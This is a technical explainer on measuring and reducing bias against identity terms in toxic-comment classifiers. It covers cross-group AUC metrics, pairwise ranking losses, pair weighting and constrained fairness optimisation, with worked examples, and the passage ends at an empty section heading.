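Kallus and Zhou developed nearly the same comparison for scores that predict crime, illness or income. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is the probability that a positive example from one group scores above a negative example from another:

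xAUC(a, b) = P(positive from group a scores above negative from group b)

If a is the subgroup and b the background, xAUC(a, b) is BNSP AUC and xAUC(b, a) is BPSN AUC. The difference between the two is the xAUC disparity.

Their main example uses data on 6,167 people from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They trained a model to rank people who didn't reoffend within two years above people who committed a violent offence. AUC was 0.737 among Black people and 0.701 among White people, so the model looked slightly better for Black people. But a Black person who didn't reoffend ranked above a White violent reoffender only 60.4% of the time, while a White person who didn't reoffend ranked above a Black violent reoffender 81.3% of the time.

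Kallus and Zhou also tried RankBoost, an algorithm that learns directly from pairs to improve the overall ranking. With it, the two figures were 59.9% and 82.7%, a slightly larger disparity. Training on pairs therefore doesn't automatically reduce bias if the algorithm ignores which groups the pairs come from.

They caution that groups may have different shares of positive examples. To call a disparity unfair, we have to assume that randomly chosen members of each group should face the same risk of misranking, even if harmless members are much rarer in one group. For toxic comments, this means judging the classifier by how it treats harmless comments about gay people, regardless of what share of comments about gay people are abusive.

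### Pairwise equal opportunity

Narasimhan and colleagues turn the matrix into a fairness requirement. Pairwise equal opportunity requires every cell to have the same value, so that the classifier is equally likely to rank a pair correctly whichever groups its comments belong to. A narrower version applies only to the cells that compare different groups. For one subgroup and its background, it requires the cross-group gap to be near zero:

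cross-group gap = |BPSN AUC − BNSP AUC|

The gap in the example is 0.25. The network that Narasimhan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia data without any correction had a gap of 0.10 for comments containing "gay".

The narrower version leaves within-group accuracy to a separate requirement, partly because labels can be less consistent across groups than within them. If sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking videos, their ratings may be reliable within each topic but hard to compare across topics. The full matrix also grows from four cells for two groups to 81 for nine, and some cells may contain too few pairs. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore offer a looser version that averages each group's results over all the groups it is compared with.

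A poor classifier can have a small gap. Random scores give 0.5 for both AUCs and a gap of zero, while a classifier with a BPSN AUC of 0.94 and a BNSP AUC of 0.99 has a gap of 0.05. A developer can also close the gap by lowering the higher AUC. The two AUCs should therefore always appear next to the gap.

### What counts as the subgroup

All of these measures depend on correctly identifying which comments mention the group. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) examines how errors in group labels affect AUC-based fairness in socioeconomic data and deepfake detection. Toxicity datasets are also vulnerable to such errors. Suppose the true BPSN AUC is 0.75, but a word list wrongly flags some harmless background comments as mentioning the group, and these make up a fifth of the comments counted as harmless mentions. If the classifier ranks all of them below every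 toxic background comment, the measured AUC rises to 0.80 and understates the bias.

The background can also hide bias. For comments about Muslims, it includes comments about gay people, Jews and every other group. If the classifier also raises the scores of those comments, the toxic ones rank above harmless mentions of Muslims more easily, which increases the BPSN AUC. Insults that name no group would be a harder test because their scores aren't raised in this way.

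A low BPSN AUC also doesn't prove that the identity term caused the error. Harmless comments about a group may be angrier than other harmless comments, or come from more heated discussions. Template sentences reduce this problem because only the identity term changes, but they are much simpler than real comments.

### The 2019 Jigsaw competition score

In 2019, Jigsaw ran a public competition for classifiers trained on Civil Comments. It ranked entries by a single score, which Garg and colleagues describe as the overall AUC combined with averages of the three subgroup measures:

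score = 0.25 · AUC + 0.25 · M(subgroup AUC) + 0.25 · M(BPSN AUC) + 0.25 · M(BNSP AUC)

M is a power mean with exponent −5. For the values m₁ to m_N of one measure across N identities,

M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + … + m_N⁻⁵) / N)^(−1/5)

The competition used nine identities: male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Black, White, and psychiatric or mental illness. *Fair Enough* (2023) places this average in the same family as the ordinary mean (exponent 1) and the harmonic mean (exponent −1). The lower the exponent, the more the result depends on the lowest values.

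If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary mean is 0.928 and the power mean is 0.908. A small improvement for the ninth identity raises the power mean about four times as much as the same improvement for one of the others. If the ninth identity had 0.90 instead, the ratio would be only about 1.4. Improving the worst-served groups therefore raises the score most, but the difference is large only when those groups are far behind.

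The score doesn't directly measure equal treatment. For one identity, a BPSN AUC of 0.90 and a BNSP AUC of 0.98 add as much to the score as 0.94 for both, although the cross-group gap is 0.08 in the first case and zero in the second. A classifier that improves on all comments can also raise all four parts of the score without becoming less biased relative to its accuracy.

Chance errors are larger in small subgroups, and the power mean gives extra weight to a value that is low by chance. *MAFIA* (2024), which tests a debiasing method for language models, counts 5,155 comments about women in the competition's test set but only 1,065 about gay or lesbian people.

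Researchers still use these measures. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate-speech dataset, reports the three power means separately for ten groups, so it is easier to see which kind of error changed. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) does the same, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies the measures to language models with compressed weights.

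### Two versions of the Perspective model

Borkan and colleagues used their five measures to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. For the sixth version, Jigsaw had added harmless, mostly short texts containing certain identity terms to the training data. The table shows results on the template sentences, with the first version's score before each arrow and the sixth version's after it.

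| Identity term | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Negative average equality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.35 → 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.32 |
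| straight | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.98 | −0.26 → −0.17 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored above a toxic sentence without the word in 57% of pairs. Yet subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, which means that among sentences containing it, a toxic one scored above a harmless one in about 98% of pairs. The main problem was that scores for sentences with the word were shifted upward. For "straight", the shift was downward, and harmless sentences with the word tended to score lower than other harmless sentences.

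The sixth version made far fewer ranking errors. For "gay", the cross-group gap fell from 0.43 to 0.16. But the negative equality gap hardly changed. Its value of 0.47 means that harmless sentences with "gay" still scored above other harmless sentences in 97% of pairs. For "bisexual" and "black", this gap grew even though BPSN AUC improved. Most of the upward shift in scores remained, but it caused fewer harmless sentences to rank above toxic ones.

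On real comments, the AUCs were lower and varied more between groups. Both versions tended to score harmless comments about identities too high. The bias was strongest for comments about Black people, gay or lesbian people and Jews, and weakest for those about men, Christians and Asians.

The sixth version did better than the first for most identities on comments shorter than 100 characters. Comments about Black and Asian people were exceptions, and Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for either group. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The first version had been most biased on short comments, so it had more bias to correct there, but Borkan and colleagues also think the improvement may not have carried over to longer ones.

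## Pairwise binary cross-entropy, step by step

A classifier can't learn directly from the number of misranked pairs. Training makes small changes to the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss, but a small change usually leaves every pair in the same order. The count then stays constant, so its slope is zero and gives no direction. Pairwise binary cross-entropy is a smooth substitute for this count.

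### A smooth count of misranked pairs

Suppose a toxic comment has the logit s⁺ and a harmless one has the logit s⁻. The sigmoid function can turn the difference between them into a probability that the toxic comment ranks higher:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)))

The toxic comment ought to rank higher, so the label for the pair is 1. Binary cross-entropy for a label of 1 is −ln(P), which gives

L = ln(1 + e^(−(s⁺ − s⁻)))

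If the toxic comment's logit is higher by 3, the loss is 0.05. If the harmless comment's logit is higher by 3, the loss is 3.05. Tied logits give a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Burges (2010) points out in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* that training therefore still pushes two comments apart when their scores are equal.

Every misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so the share of misranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, if the average loss on BPSN pairs is 0.07, the BPSN AUC is at least about 0.90.

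Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) proposed this loss for web search in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*. They used it to train RankNet, a neural network that sorts web pages by relevance, on data from 17,004 search queries. RankNet compares only pages returned for the same query, which limits the number of pairs. Comments have no queries, so any toxic comment can form a pair with any harmless one. Other papers, such as *Enhancing Personalized Ranking With Differentiable Group AUC Optimization* (2023), call the same formula the pairwise logistic loss.

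The label for a pair can also lie between 0 and 1, which suits datasets that record the share of raters who found a comment toxic. For a target T and a difference m = s⁺ − s⁻, the RankNet loss is

L = −T · m + ln(1 + e^m)

One way to choose T is to ask one random rater about each comment and use the probability that only the first is called toxic, counting a tie as half. If 50% of raters call the first comment toxic and 40% the second, T is 0.55, and the loss is lowest when the first logit is only 0.20 above the second. Hard labels with a cut-off at 0.5 would make the first comment toxic and the second harmless, and training would push their logits apart as strongly as it would for a threat and a thank-you note with the same two logits.

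### Hinge, squared and exponential losses

Several other losses use the same difference m. The table shows the size of each loss's slope, which measures how strongly it pushes the two logits apart, for one pair in the right order and two in the wrong order.

| Loss | Formula | Push at m = 3 | Push at m = −0.6 | Push at m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise binary cross-entropy | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
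| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 0 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Square | (1 − m)² | −4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.05 | 1.82 | 20.1 |

The negative value for the square loss means it pulls the logits back together when the toxic comment's logit is already much higher. The hinge loss avoids this, but according to the survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) it isn't consistent, meaning that even with unlimited data, minimising it may not give the best possible AUC. The other four losses are consistent.

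Researchers disagree about how strongly a loss should correct severe errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, favour the squared hinge because its gradient grows with the size of the error and falls to zero once a pair is well separated. Burges and colleagues had argued that a loss with a roughly linear tail, like theirs, should cope better with wrong labels than a quadratic one. Wrong labels are a concern for toxic comments because raters often disagree. If a hostile comment about Muslims is mislabelled "non-toxic" and scores 3 above a mild insult labelled "toxic", the squared hinge's gradient on that pair is more than eight times as large as that of pairwise binary cross-entropy.

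### One update

Suppose a classifier gives an insult without any identity term a logit of 0.4 and "I am a gay man" a logit of 1.0. Their toxicity scores are 0.60 and 0.73, so they are in the wrong order. The difference between the logits is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the loss is ln(1 + e^0.6), or 1.04.

The slopes of the loss are

slope for s⁺ = −1 / (1 + e^(s⁺ − s⁻)) = −0.65

slope for s⁻ = 1 / (1 + e^(s⁺ − s⁻)) = 0.65

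Training moves against the slope, so it pushes the insult's logit up and the harmless sentence's logit down equally strongly. If a step of size 0.5 changed the logits directly, they would become 0.72 and 0.68, putting the pair in the right order with a loss of 0.67.

Pointwise binary cross-entropy pushes both logits in the same directions as the pairwise loss. Its slope is −0.40 for the insult and 0.73 for the harmless sentence, so it pushes the harmless sentence's logit down slightly harder than the pairwise loss does. The two losses differ more when both scores are low. If the insult has a logit of −3.0 and the harmless sentence has −2.4, the pointwise slope for the harmless sentence is only 0.08, because its predicted probability is already close to 0. The pairwise slope is still 0.65, because the difference between the logits is still −0.6. The pairwise loss can therefore correct ranking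 errors among low scores, where the pointwise loss barely lowers the harmless sentence's logit.

The pairwise push can also be small when the harmless sentence still scores too high. If the insult has a logit of 3.0 and the harmless sentence stays at 1.0, the push falls to 0.12 because the order is right. But the harmless sentence still scores 0.73, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 would remove it.

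A training step changes the logits by changing the classifier's parameters. The one-word classifier's logit is b, plus w if the comment contains "gay". Only the harmless comment in this pair contains the word, so the slope of the loss with respect to w is 0.65, and the step lowers w. The slope with respect to b is −0.65 + 0.65 = 0, because b contributes equally to both logits. If both comments contained "gay", the slope with respect to w would be 0 for the same reason. In such a classifier, only pairs that compare the subgroup with the background can change the word's weight.

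### Random pairs keep the bias

A developer might expect to reduce the bias simply by training on random pairs. But few of these pairs contain the error that needs correcting. In the Wikipedia data that *Wiki Talk Comments Toxicity Prediction* uses, 1.3% of comments contain a term for sexuality, and 37% of those are toxic. With 9.7% of all comments toxic, pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment divide as follows:

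| Toxic comment | Harmless comment | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | 94.2% |
| Mentions sexuality | Background (BNSP) | 4.9% |
| Background | Mentions sexuality (BPSN) | 0.86% |
| Mentions sexuality | Mentions sexuality | 0.05% |

BPSN pairs, which lower the weight of an identity term, make up less than 1% of all pairs. BNSP pairs, which raise that weight, are almost six times as common.

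We can calculate the result for a classifier that only checks whether a comment contains a term for sexuality. Its difference m is −w for BPSN pairs and w for BNSP pairs. Training stops changing w when the upward and downward pushes balance:

0.0086 / (1 + e^(−w)) = 0.049 / (1 + e^w)

This simplifies to e^w = 0.049 / 0.0086, or about 5.7, so w = 1.74. Pointwise training gives the same weight. In both cases e^w is the odds that a comment with the term is toxic, divided by the odds for a comment without it. Comparing comments in pairs therefore does not by itself reduce this weight. To reduce it, the developer has to make BPSN pairs count for more than their natural share.

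### A training step with all the pairs

The full algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch with a fixed number of comments of each type: toxic background, harmless background, toxic subgroup and harmless subgroup.
2. Run the classifier once on each comment to get its logit.
3. Pair every toxic comment with every harmless one, sort the pairs into BPSN, BNSP, within-subgroup and within-background pairs, and average the pairwise loss over each kind.
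4. Multiply each average by a weight and add up the results.
5. Add the pointwise loss.
6. Calculate the slope of the total and update the classifier's parameters.

The total loss is

L = L_point + λ₁ · L_BPSN + λ₂ · L_BNSP + λ₃ · L_subgroup + λ₄ · L_background

where L_point is ordinary binary cross-entropy. The developer can fix the weights λ in advance or have an algorithm adjust them during training.

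For the eight comments from the AUC example, converting the scores back into logits and applying step 3 gives an average loss of 0.37 for BPSN pairs, 0.17 within the subgroup, 0.07 within the background and 0.03 for BNSP pairs. Only the BPSN pairs include a ranking error, but the other averages are above zero because the loss also depends on how far apart the logits in each pair are.

*Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) draws batches by label and group because uniform sampling can miss a group completely. With the Wikipedia data, 44% of random 100-comment batches would contain no harmless comment about sexuality, and so no BPSN pair for that topic.

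Drawing comments this way distorts the pointwise loss. If half of each batch is toxic, the classifier is trained as if half of all comments were toxic, and its probabilities come out too high. To prevent this, the developer can compute the pointwise loss on a separate random batch or multiply each comment's term by a correction factor. Harmless comments about sexuality are about 0.8% of the Wikipedia data but 25% of a batch with equal numbers of each type, so their terms are multiplied by 0.8/25, or about 0.03.

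### Batch size and the number of pairs

The 127,820 comments in the Wikipedia training set form about 1.4 billion pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment. Yao and colleagues note that the computation needed to process all pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size. Working in batches reduces the computation per pair. A batch with 16 comments of each of four types contains 1,024 pairs, but the classifier processes only the 64 comments, and the pairs are then compared by subtracting scores. Burges describes the same speedup for RankNet, where adding up all the gradients on each page's score before updating the network reduced training time from nearly quadratic to nearly linear in the number of pages per query.

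More pairs don't provide proportionally more information, because each comment appears in many of them. Chen and colleagues show that for a batch with B toxic and B harmless comments, the random variation in the slope has the form

variance = A / B + C / B²

where A and C don't depend on B. Doubling the batch quadruples the number of pairs, but it usually only about halves the variance.

Some of this randomness is useful. Chen and colleagues describe situations in which many pairs are badly misranked but their average push toward correcting the ranking is weak, so progress depends on random variation between batches. If A is also close to zero in the correcting direction, that variation shrinks with the square of the batch size, so training with larger batches can take much longer to escape these situations.

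Researchers have also found ways to use fewer pairs. One method pairs each harmless example with a single toxic one, but *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* warns that this can work poorly when examples with the same label vary a lot. *Large-scale Robust Deep AUC Maximization* (2020) describes another method, which stores earlier examples in a buffer and pairs each new example with all of them. In a toxic-comment classifier, the buffer could hold harmless comments that mention rare groups, so that BPSN pairs are always available. The classifier would have to rescore the stored comments periodically because their logits become outdated.

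The square loss doesn't need explicit pairs at all. If the target difference is c, its average over all pairs is

average of (c − s⁺ + s⁻)² = variance of s⁺ + variance of s⁻ + (c − mean of s⁺ + mean of s⁻)²

so the classifier can process comments one at a time and keep track of the means. Yao and colleagues use this property to train with fairness constraints at a cost that grows linearly with the data. Pairwise binary cross-entropy doesn't separate in this way. The choice is therefore between a loss that is cheap on very large datasets and one that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

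### Comments about several groups, and rare groups

Narasimhan and colleagues define their pairs for groups that don't overlap, but a comment can mention several identities. The simplest solution is to form the four kinds of pair separately for each identity. A harmless comment about gay Muslims then belongs to both subgroups, and the BPSN pairs for each one push its score down. With the nine identities of the 2019 Jigsaw competition, each batch produces 36 averages instead of four.

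When each subgroup has its own background, reducing bias against one group can increase bias against another. For the Muslim subgroup, the background includes toxic comments about gay people. Training the model to rank these above harmless comments about Muslims lowers the weight of "Muslim" but raises the weight of "gay". The developer can avoid this by forming BPSN pairs only with toxic comments that mention no group.

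The number of pairs can overstate how much data there is for a rare group. By Dixon and colleagues' percentages, about 77 of the 127,820 Wikipedia comments contain the word "queer", and only about 40 of these are harmless. Those 40 comments form almost 500,000 BPSN pairs, but they are still only 40 examples of harmless use. If every batch includes 16 of them, each one appears in two out of five batches, while an ordinary harmless comment appears in about one in 7,000. A large network may memorise them, so it would help to add new comments rather than more pairs built from the same 40.

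### Why training still needs the pointwise loss

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the differences between them, so the pairwise loss stays the same. Logits of 0.4 and 1.0, which give scores of 0.60 and 0.73, have the same loss as logits of 5.4 and 6.0, which both give scores above 0.99. A classifier trained only on pairs could therefore rank comments well and still score every comment above a site's threshold.

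Burges and colleagues considered this an advantage for search, where only the order of the results matters and a model doesn't need to learn a particular level. A toxicity classifier needs the pointwise loss to set that level. The slope of the average pointwise loss with respect to b is the average predicted probability minus the fraction of comments that are toxic, so training stops changing b when the two are equal.

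The pointwise loss also limits severe ranking errors. To score a toxic comment far below a harmless one, a classifier must give the toxic comment a low logit, the harmless one a high logit, or both, and the pointwise loss penalises each. Chen and colleagues prove that

share of pairs misranked by at least M ≤ R / ln(1 + e^(M/2))

where R is the average pointwise loss on toxic comments plus the average on harmless ones. If R is 0.6, at most 28% of pairs can be misranked by 4 or more. This is a reason to train with the pointwise loss for a while before adding pairs. But the bound applies to all pairs together, and every BPSN pair could be among that 28%.

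The pointwise and pairwise losses can push a word's weight in opposite directions. In the one-word classifier, the pointwise loss alone gives "gay" a weight of 2.51, while BPSN and BNSP pairs with equal loss weights λ push it towards zero. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.01 and no other pairs, training would settle at a weight of about 0.4. Such small λ values are enough because every BPSN and BNSP pair involves the word, but only 0.5% of comments contain it, so it has little effect on the average pointwise loss. The classifier would then give comments with "gay" a score of 0.13, even though 55% of them are toxic. A full-sized classifier can do better only if it learns to recognise the toxic ones from their other words.

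### Better ranking is not equal ranking

Pairwise binary cross-entropy penalises ranking errors but has no term comparing one kind of pair with another. Suppose one classifier has an average loss of 0.30 on BPSN pairs and 0.10 on BNSP pairs, and another has 0.22 on both. With equal weights, the first has the lower total, 0.40 against 0.44, although its losses are less equal. Training could widen the gap between them if BNSP pairs were easier to improve.

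An advantage of this is that closing the gap by making the better-ranked pairs worse never lowers the loss, because moving the scores of a correctly ranked pair closer together always raises it. A developer who wants equality has to add a constraint or a penalty on the gap itself, or find weights that happen to produce equality.

### Trials on toxic comments

No published trial appears to have trained a toxicity classifier with pairwise binary cross-entropy on identity-based pairs and reported its errors on subgroups. The 2019 Jigsaw competition would have been a natural place to try this, because its score was made up entirely of AUCs. But in *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which describes an entry in the top 5%, yurayli lists a custom loss or sample weighting as the remedy for bias and mentions no pairwise loss. The entry used binary cross-entropy, with the share of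 raters who called a comment toxic as its label. More recently, Surana compared ordinary training with reweighting and with a method that focuses on the worst-served group, neither of which uses pairs.

A later Jigsaw competition asked participants to rank comments by severity. In maze508 (2022), in *[Top 1.7%] Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, a participant reports that a margin ranking loss, which is a hinge loss on pairs, always did better than binary cross-entropy. This suggests that pairwise training can work on toxic comments, but the evidence is weak because the participant's validation scores tended to rise when the public leaderboard scores fell, and the competition didn't measure bias against identity terms.

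The closest test is an experiment by Narasimhan and colleagues on Wikipedia comments with and without the word "gay". They trained a convolutional neural network on pairs, in batches of 100, with a hinge-based loss instead of the logistic one. Without correction, the network had a cross-group gap of 0.10, which supports the calculation that unweighted pairs don't remove the bias. The experiment didn't include a pointwise classifier, so it can't show whether training on pairs reduced or increased the bias.

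They also trained a version in which harmless comments containing "gay" counted for more. They chose the weight so that the ratio of harmless to toxic comments was the same with and without the word:

weight = (0.91 / 0.09) / (0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 12.4

The gap fell to 0.014, and AUC was still 0.97. In the one-word classifier, the same weighting would make BPSN and BNSP pairs count equally and so reduce the word's weight to zero. The result is encouraging because the ranking became much more equal without a constraint or a visible drop in AUC. But it comes from one word in one dataset, and balancing the data this way might also have worked with a pointwise loss.

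Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on the choice of loss, although their tasks don't involve identity groups. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on eight text tasks. The task closest to toxicity was ranking comments labelled as expressing annoyance above others, where ordinary cross-entropy gave an AUC of 83.0%. The table shows the results for pairwise training from the start and after a warm-up with cross-entropy.

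| Pairwise loss | AUC from the start | AUC after warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise binary cross-entropy | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| Hinge | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| Squared hinge | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Square | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Exponential | 81.2% | 83.4% |

Results varied by 0.6 to 1.9 points between runs, so differences of about a point could be due to chance. But pairwise binary cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on all eight tasks when training began with it. After a warm-up, it did better only on the annoyance task, by 0.1 points, while the squared hinge did better on five of the eight. These experiments replaced the pointwise loss instead of adding a pairwise loss to it, so they don't test the algorithm described above. They still suggest keeping the pointwise loss throughout training and trying the squared hinge as an alternative on pairs with reliable labels.

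## Deciding how much each kind of pair should count

BNSP pairs far outnumber BPSN pairs in the Wikipedia data, so a developer who wants to reduce the bias has to change how much each kind of pair counts. Narasimhan and colleagues tested several ways to do this on Wikipedia comments, including fixed weights, a correlation penalty, a constraint on the cross-group gap and an objective that maximises the lowest AUC.

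### Fixed weights that balance the labels

The simplest method weights comments so that those with and without the identity term have the same mix of labels. Comments without "gay" include about 10.1 harmless ones for every toxic one, but comments with it include only 0.82, so each harmless comment with the word has to count about 12.4 times.

Narasimhan and colleagues give each comment a weight α and multiply the two weights in a pair:

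pair weight = α(toxic comment) · α(harmless comment)

Harmless comments with "gay" have α = 12.4, and all other comments have α = 1. BPSN pairs therefore count 12.4 times as much as BNSP pairs, which makes up for BPSN pairs being rarer. Pairs in which both comments contain "gay" also count 12.4 times as much as BNSP pairs.

The factor depends on the group and the dataset. On Civil Comments, 28% of the comments about gay or lesbian people are toxic, compared with about 8% of all comments, so the factor is about 4.5. For the word "black" on Wikipedia, it is only about 1.2, based on Dixon and colleagues' percentages, so balancing the labels will hardly help if a classifier is biased against that word.

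The method corrects only the bias that comes from unequal label proportions. Narasimhan and colleagues show this with simulated lists in which 10% of items belong to a minority group, whatever their label. The labels are already balanced across the groups, so all the weights are about 1, and the cross-group gap stays at 0.28. Balancing also failed on a real task, ranking people by expertise. The uncorrected model ranked a female expert above a male non-expert 99% of the time, but a male expert above a female non-expert only 3% of the time. With balanced weights, these figures were 98% and 8%.

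### A penalty on correlation

A classifier can predict toxicity accurately on average for each group and still rank some kinds of pair far less accurately than others. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proves this with a model much like the one-word classifier. The one-word classifier's scores of 0.55 and 0.09 exactly match the observed shares of toxic comments, but it gets every BPSN pair wrong and every BNSP pair right.

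Their solution keeps the pointwise loss and adds a penalty calculated on pairs. For toxic comments and a single identity, it would be

L = L_point + |correlation between m and B|

where m is the toxic comment's logit minus the harmless comment's logit, and B is 1 for BNSP pairs and −1 for BPSN pairs. The correlation is zero when both kinds of pair have the same average m. In the eight-comment example from the section on AUC, the average is 3.96 for BNSP pairs and 1.30 for BPSN pairs, and the correlation is 0.78. Training can lower the penalty by moving the logits in BPSN pairs further apart or those in BNSP pairs closer together. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't help, because the correlation stays the same.

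Beutel and colleagues tested the penalty on a large recommender system in which the group of interest made up about 0.2% of items. They showed users two randomly chosen relevant items in random order and recorded which one they clicked. When only one of the items belonged to the group, the original system was 35.6% more likely to rank the clicked item higher if it came from outside the group. The penalty reduced this gap to 2.6%. Accuracy fell for items outside the group, but overall user engagement stayed about the same in most live tests. The result is encouraging because many identity terms are just as rare, but predicting clicks is a different task from recognising toxicity.

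The penalty doesn't guarantee equal AUCs, because it compares average values of m. Suppose m is 2 for every BNSP pair, while half the BPSN pairs have m = 5 and the other half have m = −1. Both averages are 2, so the penalty is zero, but BNSP AUC is 1 and BPSN AUC is 0.5. Narasimhan and colleagues also object that the penalty gives developers no way to choose between fairness and accuracy. With several groups, a developer would have to tune a separate penalty weight for each.

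### A constraint on the cross-group gap

With a constraint, the developer chooses the largest acceptable gap, and the training algorithm looks for suitable weights:

maximise AUC, subject to |BPSN AUC − BNSP AUC| ≤ 0.01

The absolute value stands for two constraints, one for each direction of the gap. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, treat this kind of problem as a game between two parts of the training algorithm. One player adjusts the model, and the other adjusts a multiplier λ for each constraint. A simplified version works like this:

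1. Set both multipliers to zero, so that training only tries to improve the AUC.
2. The model player takes a training step to lower the sum L_AUC + λ₁ · (BNSP AUC − BPSN AUC − 0.01) + λ₂ · (BPSN AUC − BNSP AUC − 0.01), where L_AUC is a loss on all pairs.
3. The weight player measures both AUCs. It raises the multiplier of any constraint that the model violates and lowers the others, but never below zero.
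4. The algorithm saves a copy of the model and returns to step 2.

In the eight-comment example, BNSP AUC is 1 and BPSN AUC is 0.75, so the gap is 0.24 larger than permitted. With a step size of 0.5, λ₁ rises from 0 to 0.12, while λ₂ stays at zero. In the next training step, BPSN pairs count for more and BNSP pairs count for less, because lowering BNSP AUC also narrows the gap. If the gap remains too large, λ₁ keeps rising.

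The model player needs a smooth substitute for the AUCs, and Narasimhan and colleagues use one based on the hinge loss. The weight player only needs to know the size of the gap, so it can use the actual AUCs. This matters because the substitute can be far from the truth. One hinge-based upper bound on BNSP AUC minus BPSN AUC is

average of max(0, 1 + m) over BNSP pairs + average of max(0, 1 − m) over BPSN pairs − 1

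For the eight comments, this bound is 4.3, while the true gap is 0.25. The bounds for the two directions always add up to at least 2, so no classifier could get both below 0.01. A weight player that relied on them would keep raising at least one multiplier even after the true gap had closed.

### Why the result is a random mixture

The two players may never converge on a single model. Suppose training can produce only two models. Model A has a BPSN AUC of 0.90, a BNSP AUC of 0.98 and the better overall AUC. Model B has a BPSN AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 0.94. While λ₁ is small, the model player chooses A. A's BPSN AUC is too far below its BNSP AUC, so λ₁ rises until the model player switches to B. B's gap is too large in the other direction, so λ₁ falls, λ₂ rises and the model player returns to A.

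A mixture of models A and B satisfies the constraint, although neither does alone. If the system uses A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, both AUCs average 0.953. Cotter and colleagues show that such a mixture exists under general conditions, even when no single model is stable. The algorithm therefore returns a set of saved models and a probability for each. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes using such a mixture by drawing a model at random and making the prediction with it.

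Randomness can also improve accuracy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which a classifier must flag the same share of each group. The only non-random classifiers that meet this requirement flag everything or nothing, and both are wrong half the time. A random classifier meets it with an error rate of 3/8.

Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so there is no need to keep thousands of saved networks, which would be impractical. The two constraints for "gay" require at most three models. Two constraints for each of the nine identities in the 2019 Jigsaw competition would require at most 19.

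With a random mixture of models, a moderation site could remove a comment today and accept an identical one tomorrow. The ranking guarantee also applies only when the same model scores both comments in a pair. If a site draws a new model for every comment, its queue will contain scores from different models, and the constraint does not cover comparisons between them. Drawing one model for the whole queue would be safer.

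Developers who want a single model instead of a mixture can keep the last one from training. *FairGBM* (2022), which applies the two-player method to decision trees, notes that this model often performs about as well as the mixture but lacks its guarantees. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) instead fixes the multipliers at their learned values and trains one classifier with them, which may reduce accuracy or slightly violate the constraints. In pairwise training, the learned multipliers would become fixed pair weights. Developers can also convert the mixture into a fixed rule, but *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) reports that an earlier conversion method tends to give similar cases very different predictions. For example, "I am a gay man" could be labeled toxic and "I'm a gay man" non-toxic.

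### Maximising the lowest AUC

A classifier can satisfy a constraint by lowering its higher AUC. The worst-case objective avoids this incentive:

maximise the smallest of BPSN AUC, BNSP AUC and overall AUC

The same two-player method works here, with the weight player moving weight to whichever AUC is lowest. Worsening the ranking of well-ranked pairs never raises the lowest AUC.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two approaches on their simulated data. The constrained version had to equalise the two cross-group cells of the matrix, and likewise the two within-group cells. The worst-case version maximised the sum of the lower cross-group AUC and the lower within-group AUC. In the table, the positive item is the one that should rank higher.

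| Positive item | Negative item | No correction | Constraints | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 0.941 | 0.743 | 0.881 |
| Majority | Minority | 0.980 | 0.769 | 0.930 |
| Minority | Majority | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.897 |
| Minority | Minority | 0.894 | 0.797 | 0.935 |

Both methods reduced the larger of the two gaps from 0.28 to 0.05. But the constrained model was worse than the uncorrected one on three of the four kinds of pair, and its overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The worst-case model had an overall AUC of 0.89 and was better than the constrained one on every kind of pair. When only the cross-group gap mattered, the two methods did about equally well on this data, each with an AUC of 0.86.

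### The experiment with "gay"

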